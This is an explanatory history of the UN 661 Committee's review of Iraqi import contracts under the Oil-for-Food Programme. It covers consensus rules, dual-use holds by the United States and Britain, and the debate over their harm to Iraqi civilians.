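# Iraq's 661 Committee, dual-use contract review and the Oil-for-Food scandal

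## What were the 661 Committee and the Oil-for-Food Programme?

The United Nations Security Council administered trade sanctions on Iraq through the 661 Committee from August 1990 until 2003. All fifteen Council members sat on the committee. It was named after Resolution 661, which imposed the sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait. From 1996 the committee also supervised the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold oil and the buyers paid into an escrow account that the UN controlled. Most of the money bought food, medicine and other civilian goods for Iraqis. The rest went mainly to war reparations, with small shares for weapons inspections and the UN's own costs.

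The fullest account of the programme comes from the inquiry that Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2004 under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) reports that 248 companies bought Iraqi oil through the programme and paid more than $64.2 billion for it. About $34.5 billion of the proceeds paid for goods for central and southern Iraq, and UN agencies spent about $2.2 billion on goods for the north. Some 5,704 companies supplied these goods. People who design international agreements on AI study the case because such an agreement might have to allow advanced chips for permitted uses and block them for forbidden ones, and the 661 Committee tried to make that kind of distinction for all of a country's imports.

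### The embargo and the disarmament terms

Iraqi troops entered Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which prohibited most trade and financial dealings with Iraq but made exceptions for medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", for food. The resolution also set up a committee to examine reports on how the resolution was working and to ask governments what they were doing to apply it. At that point there was no plan for the committee to approve contracts worth billions of dollars, as it later did.

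A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, but the sanctions stayed. In Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, the Council tied them to disarmament. Iraq had to accept inspections and the destruction of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, certain ballistic missiles, and the plants that made and supported them. The Council created a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to verify this, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

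Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, expected Iraq to comply quickly to get its oil income back. Instead, he told Volcker and colleagues, Iraqi officials "decided to take the slow road". Paragraph 22 became a catchphrase in his dealings with Baghdad, as conversations about weapons kept turning to what it would take to satisfy that provision.

### Five years of refusal

Iraq could have sold oil for food much earlier than it did. In August and September 1991, after UN missions had warned of hunger and epidemics, the Council adopted Resolutions 706 and 712, which offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months, with the proceeds going into a UN account. Iraq refused. Its leaders feared that a relief scheme would remove the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions altogether, and they saw UN control of the money and distribution as an infringement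 of sovereignty. Talks in 1992 produced no agreement. In July 1993 negotiators in New York had reached a draft memorandum when the Iraqi delegation suddenly went home, because a visit by Ekeus to Baghdad had persuaded the leadership that a full lifting of sanctions was near.

By early 1995 the United States was losing support for the embargo. France, Russia and China wanted to reward Iraq for its growing cooperation with the inspectors, and Arab governments were increasingly worried about conditions in the country. The United States responded with a better offer, one that American officials intended Iraq to have "no reason to reject". This became Resolution 986, of 14 April 1995. It allowed oil sales of $1 billion every 90 days through two export routes, instead of the one allowed under the earlier plan. It also affirmed Iraq's sovereignty and left the Secretary-General more room to negotiate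 the details. Iraq rejected this offer too. Its foreign minister said that accepting it would delay the Council's consideration of paragraph 22.

On 5 August 1995 Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz threatened to end all cooperation with the inspectors unless the Council made progress on lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Three days later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan after a family quarrel. Iraqi officials claimed that he had deceived them as well, and led inspectors to a farm where a huge cache of weapons documents was locked in a chicken house. Iraq now admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 war. The Council put aside discussion of easing the sanctions.

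Once that hope was gone, Aziz later recalled, he advised Saddam Hussein to consider the oil offer because "the country was tired, the people were hungry". Negotiators met some fifty times from February 1996, and on 20 May 1996 Iraq and the UN signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the programme would work. More than five years passed between Resolution 706 and the first shipment of oil. Living conditions in Iraq had fallen sharply by 1995, according to *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service report for members of the US Congress. The Iraqi government bears at least part of the responsibility for the hardship of those years because it refused the money.

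### From food and medicine to twenty-four sectors

The first oil left Iraq on 15 December 1996, according to *In Brief* (2003), a summary by the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which administered the programme. The first food arrived in March 1997 and the first medicines in May. The Council had called the scheme a temporary measure and renewed it in phases of about six months, thirteen in all.

The Council initially capped Iraq's oil sales at $2 billion per phase. It raised the cap to $5.256 billion in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999, in Resolution 1284, partly to give Iraq a reason to let inspectors back in. Despite the higher cap, Iraq earned only about $3 billion in the fourth phase, in the second half of 1998, because oil was selling for less than $10 a barrel and Iraq's wells and pipelines were in poor repair. Two years later, with no cap and oil at $25.50 a barrel, it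 earned almost $9.6 billion in a single phase, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The range of goods Iraq could buy grew along with the programme's income. Early in 1998 Annan reported that food and medicine were losing much of their benefit because basic services were breaking down, and that May he authorised an enlarged plan with money for civilian infrastructure. In June the Council let Iraq import oil industry spare parts, up to $300 million at first and $600 million from March 2000. Annan later added more sectors, including housing and mine clearance. Ten more followed in 2002, including construction, justice, culture, religious affairs and the Board of Youth and Sports. By 2003 the programme covered twenty-four sectors, and Volcker and colleagues judge that it had gone far beyond an ordinary relief operation. This growth changed the committee's work, because equipment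 for power stations, telephone exchanges and oil terminals raises many more questions about military use than a shipment of flour does.

Oil exports under the programme stopped on 20 March 2003, when the US-led invasion began. The Council lifted the economic sanctions on 22 May and closed the programme on 21 November. Published totals for the goods delivered differ. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Fact Sheet* lists about $31 billion of supplies delivered by the closing date and another $8.2 billion still in production or on the way. The Congressional Research Service reports about $39 billion delivered, which appears to be the sum of those two figures.

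### Who did what

Before the programme, the 661 Committee mostly handled exceptions to the sanctions. Donors had to notify it if they wanted to send food to Iraqis, and apply for its approval to send other essential goods. The programme made the committee a regulator. It now had to approve the price formula for Iraq's oil every month and, in the first three years, review every contract for goods entering the country. Volcker and colleagues call this operational role "unprecedented".

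The UN Secretariat ran the programme day to day. In October 1997 Annan merged the Iraq work of two departments into the Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), under Benon Sevan, who led it to the end. Customs experts at OIP checked each goods contract before it went to the committee. For each phase, Iraq drew up a distribution plan listing its intended purchases, and the Secretary-General approved it. With its annexes, the plan ran to thousands of pages. Private firms under UN contract monitored the oil leaving Iraq and the goods arriving.

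The weapons inspectors also helped monitor Iraq's imports. Under Resolution 1051, of March 1996, UNSCOM and the IAEA were to receive notice of dual-use goods (civilian goods that could also serve a military purpose) bound for Iraq and check where they ended up. According to Iraqi officials whom Volcker and colleagues interviewed, the regime frequently told civilian ministries to buy goods for the defence ministry, the military industries and the intelligence service, none of which could lawfully take part in the programme. The Ministry of Agriculture was one of the main channels, and trucks and other vehicles were the most common item. Farmers and the army can use the same model of truck, so inspectors could learn little by examining one at the border and had to check who was using it after delivery. From 1998 until November 2002, no UN weapons inspectors were working inside Iraq to do so.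 The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, but Iraq did not let it in for almost three years.

The Iraqi government bought and distributed goods for the fifteen governorates of central and southern Iraq, where it ran a rationing system with about 40,000 employees. The Council did not trust Saddam Hussein to treat people fairly in the three northern governorates of Dohuk, Erbil and Suleimaniyah, where most people were Kurds. So nine UN agencies, including the World Food Programme, the World Health Organization and UNICEF, did this work there. They were also responsible for monitoring whether distribution was fair in the rest of Iraq.

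### Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers

Iraq chose the companies that bought its oil and, outside the north, those that supplied its goods. The UN could refuse a contract but did not choose the parties, and this design decision shaped almost everything that went wrong later.

Iraq was allowed to choose its trading partners for both practical and political reasons. In 1991 the Secretary-General had advised that it would be most efficient for Iraq to market its oil through its normal trading practices, and that it would be "highly unusual" for the UN to trade oil itself. He also thought it impractical for the UN to buy the goods. And a government that had spent years rejecting relief as an insult to its sovereignty would hardly have given up the right to choose its customers. When the United States and the United Kingdom saw the draft memorandum in April 1996, they tightened the clauses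 on the escrow bank, monitoring and the north, but didn't change Iraq's right to choose its partners.

The arrangement let Iraq choose which companies got contracts. Many Iraqi witnesses told Volcker and colleagues that the government decided early on to favour companies from countries it saw as sympathetic to ending the sanctions, above all members of the Security Council. The sales figures fit this testimony. Russian companies bought more than $19.3 billion of oil, nearly a third of the total and four times as much as companies from any other country. French companies bought $4.4 billion, and Chinese companies bought $4.9 billion, counting the London subsidiary of a Chinese state firm. British companies, excluding that subsidiary, ranked twelfth, and American companies ranked twenty-sixth. Among suppliers of goods, Russian firms ranked first and French firms third, while American and British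 firms together sold only $406.5 million.

These rankings probably overstate the favouritism somewhat, because firms from disfavoured countries learned to apply through subsidiaries in favoured ones. They are also a poor guide to where the oil was used. Iraq stopped selling directly to American companies in 1998, with one exception, yet 36 percent of the oil sold under the programme reached the American market through intermediaries. Iraq still had real leverage, and from 2000 it used this to get money as well as influence, by demanding secret payments from the companies it had chosen.

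### How the committee made decisions

At its second meeting, in August 1990, the committee adopted a rule that it would decide by consensus, meaning all fifteen members had to agree. This gave every member a veto, including countries serving a two-year term. In the Security Council, a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Volcker and colleagues found no explanation for the committee's rule in the minutes.

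A second rule, the no-objection procedure, softened the first for import contracts. A contract went through if no member objected within a fixed number of days. It needed no active support, but one objection could stop it. Changing the committee's own practice or responding to an abuse still required the consent of every member, including governments whose companies were profiting from the existing arrangement.

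Outsiders saw little of the committee's work. It held 247 formal meetings between 1990 and 2003, and although its rules allowed it to open them to the public, it never did. It eventually let its chairman give public briefings. Much of the franker discussion took place in informal meetings, for which nobody kept regular minutes.

The chairman was an ambassador, generally from a Western European country without a permanent seat, while the other members mostly sent more junior diplomats. Despite this rank, the chairman had little power. One former chairman described his role as "most miserable", in a committee that the permanent five polarised and dominated. Another said that his task was to bridge the gap among the five. A third recalled that the Secretariat and the permanent members had once discussed an important sanctions matter without him. Part of the five's advantage was that they had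 followed Iraq from the beginning, while elected members left after two years and took their knowledge of the files with them. The United States and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions tight, while Russia, France and China were readier to loosen them. Because the committee decided by consensus, its most important disagreements were the hardest to settle.

The rules also did not oblige the committee to act when it learned of a violation, unless the report concerned illegal arms trafficking. In January 1999 Celso Amorim of Brazil, then president of the Security Council, issued a note on behalf of all the Council's members proposing that the sanctions committees try to clarify every alleged violation, ask the Secretariat for press reports of breaches, and write "clear provisions for strict action" into their guidelines. The same fifteen governments sat on the 661 Committee, but Volcker and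 colleagues found no sign in its meeting notes that it ever discussed the proposals, and it did not change its guidelines.

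## How was an import contract reviewed, and who put contracts on hold?

Suppose a European company agreed in 1998 to sell water pumps to an Iraqi ministry. The pumps had to appear in the distribution plan for the current phase. The company had to submit the contract through its own government, whose diplomatic mission in New York passed it to OIP. OIP sent any questions back to the company by the same route.

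Customs experts at OIP then examined the file. According to Volcker and colleagues, procedures that the committee adopted in August 1996 said the experts had to look at the details of price and value, confirm that the goods were on a categorised list of humanitarian supplies, and check that money was available to pay for them. They put their findings in a customs report, which OIP sent to the 661 Committee.

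Members had two days to object to a contract for food, medicine or health supplies, and seven days for anything else, including pumps. Under the no-objection procedure, a contract was approved if no member objected, and a single objection put it on hold. Until the Council changed the rules in 2002, a hold had no time limit, so any member could delay a contract indefinitely (MEED, *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*, 2002). The other fourteen members could not outvote the objector, so the contract stayed on hold until that government withdrew its objection.

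According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, committee members also had to hold an entire shipment even if they objected to only one item in it. An objection to one electronic controller, for example, would delay all the pumps in the same contract.

Once a contract was approved, the company could ship the goods to one of four entry points, either the port of Umm Qasr or a border crossing with Turkey, Jordan or Syria. Inspectors from a private firm under UN contract authenticated the delivery there, and the bank that held the escrow account then paid the supplier. The firm was Lloyd's Register until January 1999 and the Swiss company Cotecna after that. Suppliers had a good reason to go through the committee, since they could not be paid from Iraq's oil money without its approval. These controls did not cover goods that Iraq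 bought with other money, and the inspectors had no authority to stop or check cargo from outside the programme, even when it crossed the border at the same place.

### The 1051 list and the green list

OIP also had to check whether a contract included anything on the 1051 list, which covered items that could help Iraq make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Where necessary, it referred contracts to the IAEA and to experts at the UN weapons inspection body, first UNSCOM and later UNMOVIC. These reviewers identified any listed items, and the committee learned of them before it decided.

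Iraq could lawfully import an item on the 1051 list, such as a chemical for a civilian factory, as long as inspectors could later check that it was still there. Those checks ended when UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. The Congressional Research Service attributes the close scrutiny that the United States and Britain gave to dual-use goods, and many of their holds, to the lack of monitoring. The two governments had to judge the goods from the contract alone, and their only remaining means of control was to refuse it.

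The 1051 list affected decisions. For example, a contract for personal computers and laptops came off hold in October 2001 after the list was revised. But a member could place a hold without showing that an item was on the 1051 list or any other list. The list also had a large gap, because it dealt with weapons of mass destruction and missiles while the sanctions also banned conventional arms. A reviewer could legitimately worry about a lorry that could carry troops, but the list didn't help in deciding about it.

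Iraq's government complained about members' freedom to hold contracts. A document putting Iraq's case, circulated by the United Nations (2001), describes one contract that the United States held because, it said, the goods were on the 1051 list, although the committee's experts had given assurances that they were not. The document also describes two contracts for insecticides that the United States held as dual-use goods after the committee had approved similar contracts for the same insecticides in an earlier phase. Iraq had a strong interest in making the holds look arbitrary, and the earlier approvals could have been mistakes. Still, the complaint is consistent with the rules at the time, which did not bind a member to the experts' opinion or to its own past decisions.

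In December 1999 the Council tried to speed up contract approvals. In Resolution 1284, it directed the committee to approve lists of humanitarian goods, proposed by the Secretary-General, that would no longer need the committee's review. These became the green list. OIP could approve contracts for green-list goods itself and inform the members. Goods on the 1051 list were excluded. OIP still sometimes sent a green-list contract to the committee when its experts had a concern, such as an excessive price.

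The green list removed many goods from the committee's review. By November 2000 OIP had processed more than $2 billion of goods this way, the British minister Peter Hain told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). According to GAO, the programme spent about $30.8 billion on goods from 1997 to 2001, of which some $7.9 billion needed no review by the committee. Two-thirds of this exempt spending was on food. It included only $12 million of the $2.6 billion for electricity, and nothing for telecommunications and transport. The green list therefore helped most with goods that had seldom caused arguments. Generators, telephone exchanges and lorries still went to the committee, and Iraq was now ordering more of them.

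### Two governments did most of the reading

By March 2000 OIP had received more than 17,500 applications, or roughly a hundred a week since the programme began. Many came with long technical files. Fifteen governments were supposed to review them, but two did most of the reviewing.

The US mission in New York sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. GAO estimated that about 60 officials took part. Technical experts assessed each item's possible military use, whether it made sense for the organisation due to receive it, and how that organisation had handled similar goods before. Washington then sent its instructions to the mission, which notified OIP of any hold. The mission often also wrote to the supplier for more information, usually through the supplier's government.

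American companies needed a US export licence as well as UN approval. GAO reviewed all the licensing decisions for Iraq in 2000 and 2001 to see whether the licence was harder to get than UN approval. Of 503 applications that met the UN's requirements, the US government refused only four, all for reasons related to terrorism. The American standard was formally stricter, but the same agencies had usually already examined the contract in the UN process and could have stopped it there. The committee's rules had in effect given US export-control officials a say over every other country's sales to Iraq under the programme, apart from green-list goods.

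Britain ran a similar review with customs officers, the Export Control Department of the Department of Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Defence and other agencies. Most British holds concerned weapons of mass destruction or the way a contract was structured. British officials told Volcker and colleagues that they generally weighed the weapons risk against the humanitarian effect of a hold. Britain placed far fewer holds than the United States. According to Hansard, Hain told Parliament in March 2000 that Britain had 166 contracts on hold, less than 1% of the applications that OIP had received by then. That is a count on a single day, so it excludes holds that Britain had already lifted.

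Volcker and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of holds to the United States and 10 percent to Britain. They rely on interviews with officials, some of whom were plainly estimating, but GAO, using data from the UN Secretariat, also attributed about 90 percent of the contracts on hold in the spring of 2002 to the United States. Britain's share by value was a little larger in November 2000, at about 14 percent ($0.3 billion of $2.2 billion). The two governments sometimes held the same contract, so their shares need not add up to 100 percent.

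Sources agree less about how closely other members reviewed contracts. GAO names Norway as the only other member that reviewed all of them, but a senior customs expert at OIP told Volcker and colleagues it was well known that only the United States and Britain really reviewed applications and placed holds. Both accounts may be partly right, since a Norwegian official said that Norway never placed a hold. The Netherlands and Syria never did either, and France rarely did. Germany and Japan examined applications closely during their terms on the committee.

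Other members put less effort into reviewing contracts partly because they lacked the resources. A Portuguese official said that only the Americans and the British had the resources in place to screen them. Few governments could assign dozens of weapons and export-control specialists to another country's purchases, especially for a two-year term on the Council. Limited access to the files was another reason. Jean-David Levitte, France's former ambassador to the UN, wrote in 2004 that the complete contracts went only to the United States and Britain, which had asked for them. Levitte was defending France against accusations of complicity in Iraq's frauds, so he had a motive to stress how little it had seen. Darko Mocibob, an OIP official, partly supported his account, saying that only those two governments received full copies of all documents after Resolution 1284. Other members could presumably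 have requested full copies too.

Some governments concentrated instead on checking their own exporters. French officials said they selected the companies allowed to take part and regarded the UN Secretariat as a second filter. Russia's Ministry of Agriculture said it turned down 20 to 30 percent of applications to participate, but Russian officials said it looked at a contract's financial terms only if one of the parties raised a concern. Sweden, which was not on the committee for most of these years, passed each application through its National Board of Trade, a European Union legal office and its own mission before submitting it. These checks could keep out unsuitable companies, but each government saw only a fraction of what Iraq was buying.

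Most members relied on the United States and Britain to identify dual-use goods, but many of them then complained that the two countries were too inflexible. Neither side could easily prove its point to the other, because most members had not studied the files as closely as the United States and Britain had.

### How much was on hold

The *Weekly Update* (2002) of the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) for early March 2002 put the value of contracts on hold at $5.27 billion, compared with a British figure of about $2.2 billion a year and a half earlier. *Security Council committee places more humanitarian contracts on hold* (UN News, 2001) reported some $3.7 billion in May 2001. OIP reported the highest total in the series, almost $5.5 billion, in mid-July 2002, just before new procedures replaced the old ones.

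For three of these dates, the sources also give the total value of contracts approved since 1996. The last column below shows a rough estimate of the share on hold, calculated by dividing the value of held contracts by the combined value of approved and held contracts.

| Date | Value on hold | Contracts on hold | Approved to date | Share on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2000 | about $2.2 billion | – | almost $16 billion | 12% |
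| 11 May 2001 | about $3.7 billion | – | – | – |
| 8 March 2002 | $5.27 billion | 2,093 | $32.5 billion | 14% |
| 12 July 2002 | almost $5.5 billion | 2,200 | $35.8 billion | 13% |

The value on hold grew about two and a half times in twenty months, but the share on hold hardly changed, so most of the increase came from the growth of the programme. However, the approved total includes green-list goods, which no member could hold. Without them, the share was about 14 percent in November 2000 and nearly 18 percent in March 2002. These figures are rough because they combine British, UN and GAO data, but they suggest that the committee was also holding a somewhat larger share of the contracts it still reviewed.

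Defenders of the holds preferred to count contracts rather than dollars. Hain said in March 2000 that over 96 percent of all contracts had been approved, and the United States said later that year that 90 percent had been. Counting this way makes the holds look smaller, because the contracts on hold were unusually large. They averaged about $2.5 million each in 2002, while the average for all applications up to March 2000 was about $830,000.

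A few large contracts could also sharply change the total value on hold. In the week to 11 May 2001, the committee released 24 contracts and put 24 others on hold, yet the value on hold rose by almost $200 million. One electricity contract, worth $147 million, accounted for most of the rise.

Electricity had the most value on hold of any sector for which a figure survives. In November 2000, when the UN put the total value of contracts on hold at about $2.3 billion, electrical equipment made up $765 million, or a third, and oil industry spare parts another $325 million. In July 2002 oil parts accounted for 676 of the 2,200 contracts on hold but only $780 million of the value. The other 1,524 contracts, worth about $4.68 billion, were for what OIP called humanitarian supplies, a category that ranged from food to power stations. Even so, a larger share of oil parts was on hold, about 19 percent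 by value, against 13 percent of the other goods.

### The reasons that members gave

American officials said that their main concern throughout was to keep dual-use goods out of Iraq, above all anything that could help it build weapons of mass destruction. One of them acknowledged to Volcker and colleagues that the United States defined dual use more broadly than other members did, and said this protected the integrity of the sanctions. Among the contracts on hold in the spring of 2002, GAO lists oil-well equipment worth $9.2 million that included detonators and explosive charges. A reviewer might understandably stop at detonators, although oil companies do use explosives in wells. Another $1.5 million covered equipment for making agricultural tyres, together with insecticides that contained proscribed dual-use chemicals.

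Other contracts were held because information was missing. The United States was holding water supply trucks worth $34 million until the supplier sent further specifications of their composition and the weight they could bear. Trucks that can carry heavy water tanks can also carry other heavy loads. Britain, too, said that it often lacked basic information about goods that might be of concern. The holds placed in that week of May 2001 covered diesel locomotives, radio transmitters, water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment. The military value of such goods depends heavily on the exact model and on who uses it.

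The United States also put contracts on hold, regardless of the goods, when it believed the supplier was a front for the Iraqi government. It told the Security Council in March 2000 that such firms were passing programme money to the top of the regime. American officials wanted to make sure, too, that Iraq was not awarding contracts simply to buy political support from the suppliers' governments. High prices almost never led to a hold, even though they could have been a sign of kickbacks, secret payments that suppliers made to the Iraqi government and recovered by charging more for their goods.

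Governments placed some holds because their reviewers needed more time. Several agencies had only seven days to read a lengthy technical file and agree on it, while more files kept arriving. Under the no-objection procedure, a government that had not finished reading could either let the contract through or place a hold. These holds extended the deadline and did not mean that anyone had found a problem.

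Not all other members believed the official reasons. A Dutch official suggested that the United States was using holds to pursue regime change in Baghdad, and thought its suspicions about dual use were exaggerated. The Portuguese official who mentioned resources considered the holds restrictive, but not arbitrary or malicious.

Suppliers' slowness in providing information explains some of the long delays, but OIP's figures for March 2002 show that about four times as much, by value, was waiting for a committee member to decide. On 252 contracts, worth $499 million, the supplier had left a request for technical details unanswered for more than 60 days. OIP called these "inactive holds". On another 658 contracts, worth almost $2 billion, the supplier had answered more than 60 days earlier and the member that placed the hold had still not decided. No rule set a deadline for that decision.

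## Did the holds harm Iraqi civilians, and were they justified?

The holds almost certainly harmed Iraqi civilians, because they delayed repairs to power and water systems and made deliveries of medical equipment less useful. Nobody has managed to measure how many people fell ill or died because of them, and the best-known figure for child deaths under the sanctions rests on a survey that later research contradicts. Some holds addressed a plausible military risk. Others lasted for months after the supplier had answered every question, or stopped goods that the weapons inspectors had cleared.

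### The critics

Joy Gordon, who holds a chair in social ethics at Loyola University Chicago, has made the harshest case against the holds. She spent three years collecting confidential UN documents from anonymous sources. Her *Harper's* article *Cool War* (2002) argues that the United States had deliberately kept humanitarian goods to a minimum and turned the sanctions into "a legitimized act of mass slaughter". Her later essay *Sanctioning Death in Iraq* (2012) traces this policy to the autumn of 1990, when the US delegate refused to let a Bulgarian company deliver powdered milk that Iraq had ordered before the embargo.

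Other committee members objected too. According to Gordon, the Russian delegate told an April 2000 meeting that the problem had reached "a critical point", and the Canadian called the number of holds "excessive". The French delegate complained that almost 90 percent of telecommunications contracts were on hold, although the UN had an elaborate system for monitoring such equipment. He said a French contract for intensive-care ventilators had been pending for more than five months, even though France had promptly supplied the technical details.

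French companies had signed more than $3 billion of contracts under the programme by mid-2001, and Iraq could take this business away. Lynch (2001) reported in *Iraq Uses Its Buying Power As Leverage* that Iraq cut its trade with France nearly in half in the year after the meeting, partly because Paris opposed the secret payments Iraq was demanding from oil buyers. Russia and China were also large suppliers. But Gordon points out that Canada, Finland, Brazil and other elected members without such ties to Iraq were just as critical.

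Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, wrote to the committee's chairman in January 2002 to express "grave concern" at an "unprecedented surge" in holds. Glen Rangwala (2002), who circulated the letter on the mailing list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, reported from the accompanying data that about 30 percent of electricity contracts and of water and sanitation contracts were on hold, by value. Electricity had fared even worse in November 1999, when Sevan said that 51 percent of the electricity applications from the three latest phases were on hold, according to a news report that the Campaign archived. He also cited a UN estimate that Iraq had lost up to 20,000 tons of wheat because of holds on farm supplies, which is less than a kilogram per Iraqi.

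Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the committee in 1999 and 2000, raised a more basic objection. He asked American officials to overlook a very remote military use when a long hold would be disastrous, for example for public health. By his account, quoted by Gordon, they maintained that "even the slightest risk of proliferation was unacceptable". A State Department official said that considering the humanitarian consequences "was not our job". If these accounts are right, dozens of American officials were looking for military uses and nobody was responsible for estimating how much a hold would harm civilians.

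### What happened to particular goods

In 2001, during a drought in Iraq, the United States blocked contracts for water tankers because Iraq might use them to carry chemical weapons. Gordon reports that UNMOVIC's experts had no objection, since tankers with that type of lining were not on the 1051 list. American reviewers also worried that trucks able to bear so much weight could have conventional military uses. Some water trucks were still on hold in the spring of 2002.

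In early 2001 the United States also had holds on $280 million of medical supplies, including incubators, heart equipment and vaccines against infant hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria. In Gordon's account, American officials argued that Iraq could extract weakened live cultures from the vaccines and grow a lethal strain, and European biological weapons experts replied that this was impossible. Tetanus and diphtheria vaccines contain inactivated toxins and no living bacteria, so either the American argument was mistaken or Gordon's version of it is incomplete. The French envoy Yves Doutriaux accused the US mission of "ignoring the health of 4.7 million Iraqi children", according to a report reposted by the Global Policy Forum. In March 2001 the *Washington Post* and Reuters published stories about the holds, and the United States lifted them. The committee could also approve contracts with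 conditions instead of holding them. UN News reported that it approved four vaccine contracts, worth $10.48 million, on condition that UN observers closely monitored how Iraq used the supplies.

Contracts for dairy equipment were put on hold for fear that Iraq would use it to grow biological agents. The fear had a basis, because Iraq had begun mass-producing anthrax at a plant called Al Hakam in 1989 and lied to inspectors about the plant for years, as the Middle East Policy Council recounts. But one diplomat joked that for the Americans "two pots of yogurt in a basement" could be a weapons programme. The contracts waited for months or years, Gordon wrote in 2020 for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. Some probably came off hold only in the summer of 2002, when UN experts took over the first review and cleared most of the backlog.

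Gordon overstates her case when she writes that the United States repeatedly prevented Iraq from importing atropine, a drug that surgeons use with anaesthesia and soldiers inject as an antidote to nerve gas. Lynch reported in the *Washington Post* in December 2002 that Iraq had imported more than 3.5 million vials in five years with American approval. The United States put a later order for 1.5 million ampoules on hold, but it was approved in October 2002.

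A committee member and Iraq each delayed a blood gas analyser, which hospitals use to check how well a patient is breathing. The member put it on hold in October 1999 over dual-use concerns. OIP listed it as a top priority, and in July 2000 the member released it on condition that UN observers checked its use. Sevan (2001) told the committee in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan* that Iraq's central bank then never asked for the letter of credit that would have paid the supplier. Iraq had nonetheless complained about the machine in the Security Council.

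At least one refusal had no evident connection to weapons. In 2000 a Syrian company asked to mill flour for Iraq, which was growing wheat but lacked the mills to process it. Russia, China, France and Argentina supported the request. The US delegate said there "should be no hurry" because Iraq's flour requirement had been met and a UN study was under way. He and the British delegate blocked the request.

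### Why one missing part could idle a whole project

The committee decided on each contract separately, but Iraq could buy the pumps, pipes and power supply for a single sewage works from different suppliers under different contracts. Gordon describes a case in which Iraq was allowed to buy a sewage treatment plant but not the generator to run it. The United States also approved chlorine for purifying water while blocking the safety equipment for handling it, and medicines arrived without the refrigerators and trucks needed to keep them usable.

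Even a moderate rate of holds can stop most projects if each project needs several contracts. Suppose a power project needs five contracts and each has a 30 percent chance of being on hold, independently of the others. The chance that all five get through is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. This is only an illustration, because real holds were not independent and the 30 percent figure for electricity measures the value of contracts rather than their number. But it shows why a lot of work could remain unfinished even when the overall approval rate was high. Stalled power stations also affected water plants and hospitals, which need electricity.

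The Volcker inquiry asked an independent working group of eight researchers to study the programme's effect on Iraqis. According to the group's summary, which Volcker and colleagues published, equipment and medical supplies arrived sporadically and without coordination, which made them much less effective. The group blamed holds, administrative procedures and other obstacles, such as the Iraqi government's lack of cooperation.

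Other equipment stood idle because it was defective. The committee's rules did not let Iraq include ordinary commercial protections in its contracts, such as a bond that a supplier forfeits if the goods don't work. Suppliers received their money when the goods arrived, before anyone had tested them. Many defective items were therefore sitting in warehouses, as Sevan (2002) told the Security Council in another *Statement by Benon V. Sevan*. He had proposed a remedy in July 1999, but the committee had still not acted on it.

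### How well does the defence hold up?

American and British officials replied that the committee approved over 90 percent of contracts. This was true, but the overall rate is a poor measure for electricity and water, where the holds were concentrated.

They also blamed Iraq for much of the delay, with good reason. Britain's Peter Hain told Parliament that at the end of October 2000 the Iraqi bureaucracy was holding back $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had already approved (Hansard). That was about half the value of all contracts then on hold. Sevan's figures support Hain's claim. In June 2001, another $1.1 billion of approved contracts had been waiting an average of 73 days for Iraq's central bank to request letters of credit. According to a report by the Secretary-General, the Iraqi government also submitted its distribution plan for the 180-day phase that began in December 2000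 almost two months late (United Nations, 2001).

Iraq sometimes failed to order goods that it accused others of blocking. In March 2002 its news agency said that the United States and Britain were obstructing measles vaccines. James Larocco, a senior State Department official, answered that no such contract was on hold and that Iraq had submitted none in the current or previous phase. The committee had approved four million doses in June 2001, according to the US government's International Information Programs (2002).

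Reviewers did often lack information. When weapons experts examined Iraq's purchasing plan for the phase that began in December 2001, they found many descriptions too general to show whether an item was on the 1051 list (United Nations, 2002). With no inspectors in Iraq, it made sense to wait for a proper specification. Holds that continued long after the specification had arrived, as hundreds did in early 2002, are much harder to defend. Gordon describes a half-million-dollar contract for medical equipment whose supplier spent two years answering American questions, after which the United States gave a new reason for the hold.

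American staffing explains part of the delay. In April 2000 the United States released $275 million of contracts and told the committee that its policy had not changed, but that it had assigned more people and money to the reviews. Politics sometimes also contributed. In June 2001, while the United States was seeking votes for a new sanctions plan, it lifted holds on $80 million of Chinese contracts, including radio equipment that it had blocked as dual-use. It is hard to believe those radios had been a serious danger.

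Gordon's charge that the United States overruled the inspectors applies to only some of the contracts. She counts nearly 200 humanitarian contracts in September 2001 on which the United States and the inspectors disagreed about the 1051 list, roughly a sixth of the 1,265 humanitarian contracts on hold around the end of that year. Even for these, the inspectors' clearance did not rule out a conventional military use.

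It is also doubtful how much the holds achieved. Sevan told the Council that computers and many other items on hold were "readily available in the markets and shops of Baghdad", and that Iraq could get anything it wanted. He said members were really putting on hold the use of money from the escrow account. GAO estimated that Iraq earned more than $6 billion from oil smuggling between 1997 and 2001 and used the income to buy prohibited goods. Holds on items that were easy to smuggle mainly affected civilian ministries trying to buy them lawfully. The argument is weaker for specialised equipment, which is harder to find in shops.

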